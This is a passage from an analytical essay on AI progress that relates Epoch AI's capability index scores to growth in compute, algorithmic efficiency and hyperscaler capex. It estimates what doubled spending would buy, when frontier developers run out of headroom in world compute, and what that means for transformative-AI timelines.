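| April 2026 | 161.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
| September 2026 | 166 | GPT-6 Astra |

The last score comes from a later Epoch AI update. The best score rose by about 13 points in the year to September 2025 and 16 in the following year. This may be a slight acceleration, but it could also be noise, because the 90 percent intervals for recent models extend about three points either way.

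Meanwhile, the four hyperscalers' quarterly capex rose by 83 percent in the second of those years alone. When an input multiplies each year while the output rises by a constant amount, the output grows roughly with the logarithm of the input. Going from 1 million to 2 million chips then adds as many points as going from 10 million to 20 million, although the second step requires ten times as many additional chips. This is why Epoch AI says developers need exponentially more compute just to maintain the current pace.

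Scores rise partly because compute grows and partly because better algorithms let the same chips produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Analysts multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. If research compute grows 3.4-fold a year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, effective compute grows 8.5-fold.

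The models with the best scores haven't always used the most training compute. After GPT-4's release, the compute in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, but Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that most leading models released in that period had used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. One of them, o3, scores 147, about 21 points above GPT-4. GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, even though it probably used less compute in its final training run.

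These examples are good evidence against a fixed relationship between the size of a training run and the model's capability, but weaker evidence against a relationship between capability and research compute, which kept growing at OpenAI.

The timing of the 2024 acceleration also fits more than one explanation. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But sales of new AI compute had grown about sixfold in 2023, and many of those chips would have come into use around the time progress sped up. Developers had the same chips for models without the new reasoning methods, and those models improved by only 6 points a year, which suggests the methods mattered more. However, developers were also moving researchers and compute away from those models, so this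 isn't a clean comparison.

### What would twice the spending achieve?

These trends give a rough estimate of what extra money would do. Effective compute grows 8.5-fold a year, which is about 3.1 doublings. If the year's 14-point gain is spread evenly over those doublings, each adds about 4.5 points. If investors suddenly doubled research spending, and chip makers could supply twice as much compute at the same price, the best score would rise by an extra 4.5 points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate. The frontier would then continue to advance at 14 points a year from that higher level.

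That may be too low, because the extra compute would also help researchers find better algorithms. At the other extreme, growth in research compute could account for all of the progress, including the better algorithms. Compute growing 3.4-fold a year doubles about 1.8 times a year, so in that case each doubling would add 7.9 points, or nearly seven months of progress. Either way, doubling spending once brings later models forward by months but doesn't double the rate of progress.

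For the index to rise twice as fast, by 28 points a year, effective compute would have to grow 72-fold (8.5 × 8.5) every year instead of 8.5-fold. If algorithms still improved 2.5-fold a year, research compute would have to grow 29-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold.

The acceleration of capex in 2026 looks much smaller on this scale. If prices don't change, capex growth of 83 percent instead of 70 percent buys about 8 percent more new compute each year. That adds between half a point and one point a year to the index, which is too little to detect within the current margins of error.

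This calculation assumes that the logarithmic relationship holds beyond the range of the data. A new method could make compute much more valuable, as reasoning models did, and a shortage of good training tasks could make it less valuable. The index also measures test performance rather than usefulness. The step from 150 to 164 could matter much more to the economy than the step from 136 to 150 if it lets AI systems finish whole projects unsupervised.

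### Running out of headroom

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the industry because others still use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI points out that this can't last. In its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of world compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

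The next table sets the world's starting compute at 100 units.

| Year | OpenAI and Anthropic | World | Everyone else | The two developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 3,820 | 84% |

The share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent shortly before the end of the fifth year. It would reach 100 percent about seven months into the sixth, so the two developers couldn't quadruple their compute again that year.

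For most of this period, the two developers can grow without taking chips from anyone else. Everyone else's compute still rises 2.75-fold in the first year and doubles in the fourth. It grows by only 28 percent in the fifth, when cloud customers, recommender systems and other laboratories would compete for a small remainder. Competition for chips would probably start earlier in practice, because other users have long contracts and many would pay more to keep their chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that gaining share may be difficult and expensive.

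Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers' compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For theirs to keep quadrupling each year, the total would have to quadruple too. With price-performance improving by 49 percent a year, that would require capex to rise about 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI estimates that $1 trillion is almost 1 percent of the world's yearly output, so the 2029 figure would be around 7 percent. It thinks growth like this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

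### How well does the argument fit late 2026?

The world's compute is growing more slowly than Epoch AI assumed in May. If it grows 2.6-fold a year and the two developers still quadruple theirs, they will reach 80 percent of the total in just over three years instead of nearly five. All five frontier developers together started with 38 percent, so they will reach 80 percent in about two and a half years if their compute grows a third faster than the world's.

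It is less clear whether the developers can keep quadrupling their compute. The forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic imply that their combined power will at least triple in 2026. Newer chips also provide more compute per watt, so fourfold growth in compute is plausible and would bring the two developers' share to around 30 percent.

Growth could then slow sharply in 2027. Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's "low double-digit" forecast as 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, and OpenAI predicts that Anthropic will reach 7 to 8 gigawatts. If both companies reach those levels, their combined power will grow 1.6- to 2-fold in 2027. Assuming a third more compute per gigawatt, their compute would grow 2.1- to 2.7-fold, about as fast as the world's has been growing. Their share of the world's compute would then stop rising at around 30 percent, even though most of the room for it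 to rise would remain.

That forecast for Anthropic comes from a competitor and predates many of the company's largest contracts, so it may well be too low. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. But the company's heavy use of expensive short-term capacity suggests that taking compute from other users had already become costly.

The hyperscalers' ability to pay is a more immediate limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capex at the five largest was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon did have negative cash flow after investment that quarter, according to Business Standard. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion. The 2027 capex forecasts of $1 trillion to $1.163 trillion imply that growth will slow from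 about 83 percent to between 33 and 55 percent. If price-performance keeps improving by 49 percent a year, new compute would grow 2- to 2.3-fold.

Individual data centers are growing faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth makes larger training runs possible at a single site. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is now the largest, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by January 2028, but the largest data center would have to pass that level several months earlier to stay on trend.

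Progress would continue more slowly after the headroom runs out. If capex stopped growing after 2026, price-performance kept improving at the same rate and no chips were retired, the world's stock of compute would still grow about 1.9-fold in 2027, 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.6-fold in 2029. If research kept the same share of compute and algorithms improved as before, the index would rise by about 10 points in the first year and 9 in the third, compared with 14 a year now. Progress would slow further if slower growth in compute also held back algorithms. Developers could postpone the slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's compute, but maintaining 3.4-fold annual growth from a 30 percent share would use up all the headroom in less than two years.

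### Should capex shorten AI timelines?

The spending data can support a good case for transformative AI soon even if most of the money doesn't go to research, because the case depends only on fast growth. Frontier developers' compute has been growing faster than the totals, and much of the investment for the next two years is already under contract. If capex falls short of expectations, the leading laboratories could still keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's compute. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI found that developers could probably overcome each of the possible limits on power, data and compute to 2030.

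Steady progress on the index may also be enough for transformative AI. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, has grown exponentially while the index has risen linearly. If AI starts to do much of the research, the relationship between compute and progress could change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month.

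The best reply is that the trend already reflects most of this growth. The index rose by 14 points a year while capex was growing by 70 percent a year and developers were increasing their share of world compute. Anyone who forecasts from that trend is already assuming that spending will keep growing exponentially. Shortening the forecast again because capex has reached $750 billion would count the same evidence twice. Only growth above the earlier rate justifies a change, and the extra growth in 2026 adds at most one point a year to the index, some of which is offset by higher component prices.

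This reply seems right to me about the totals, but short timelines could still be right. That depends on how many more points transformative AI requires and how long spending can keep growing. If it requires another 20 points, the current pace would get there in early 2028, before the headroom is likely to run out. If it requires 60 more points, most of the progress would have to come after frontier developers' compute can no longer grow faster than the world's, so we couldn't reliably predict its arrival from today's capex growth.
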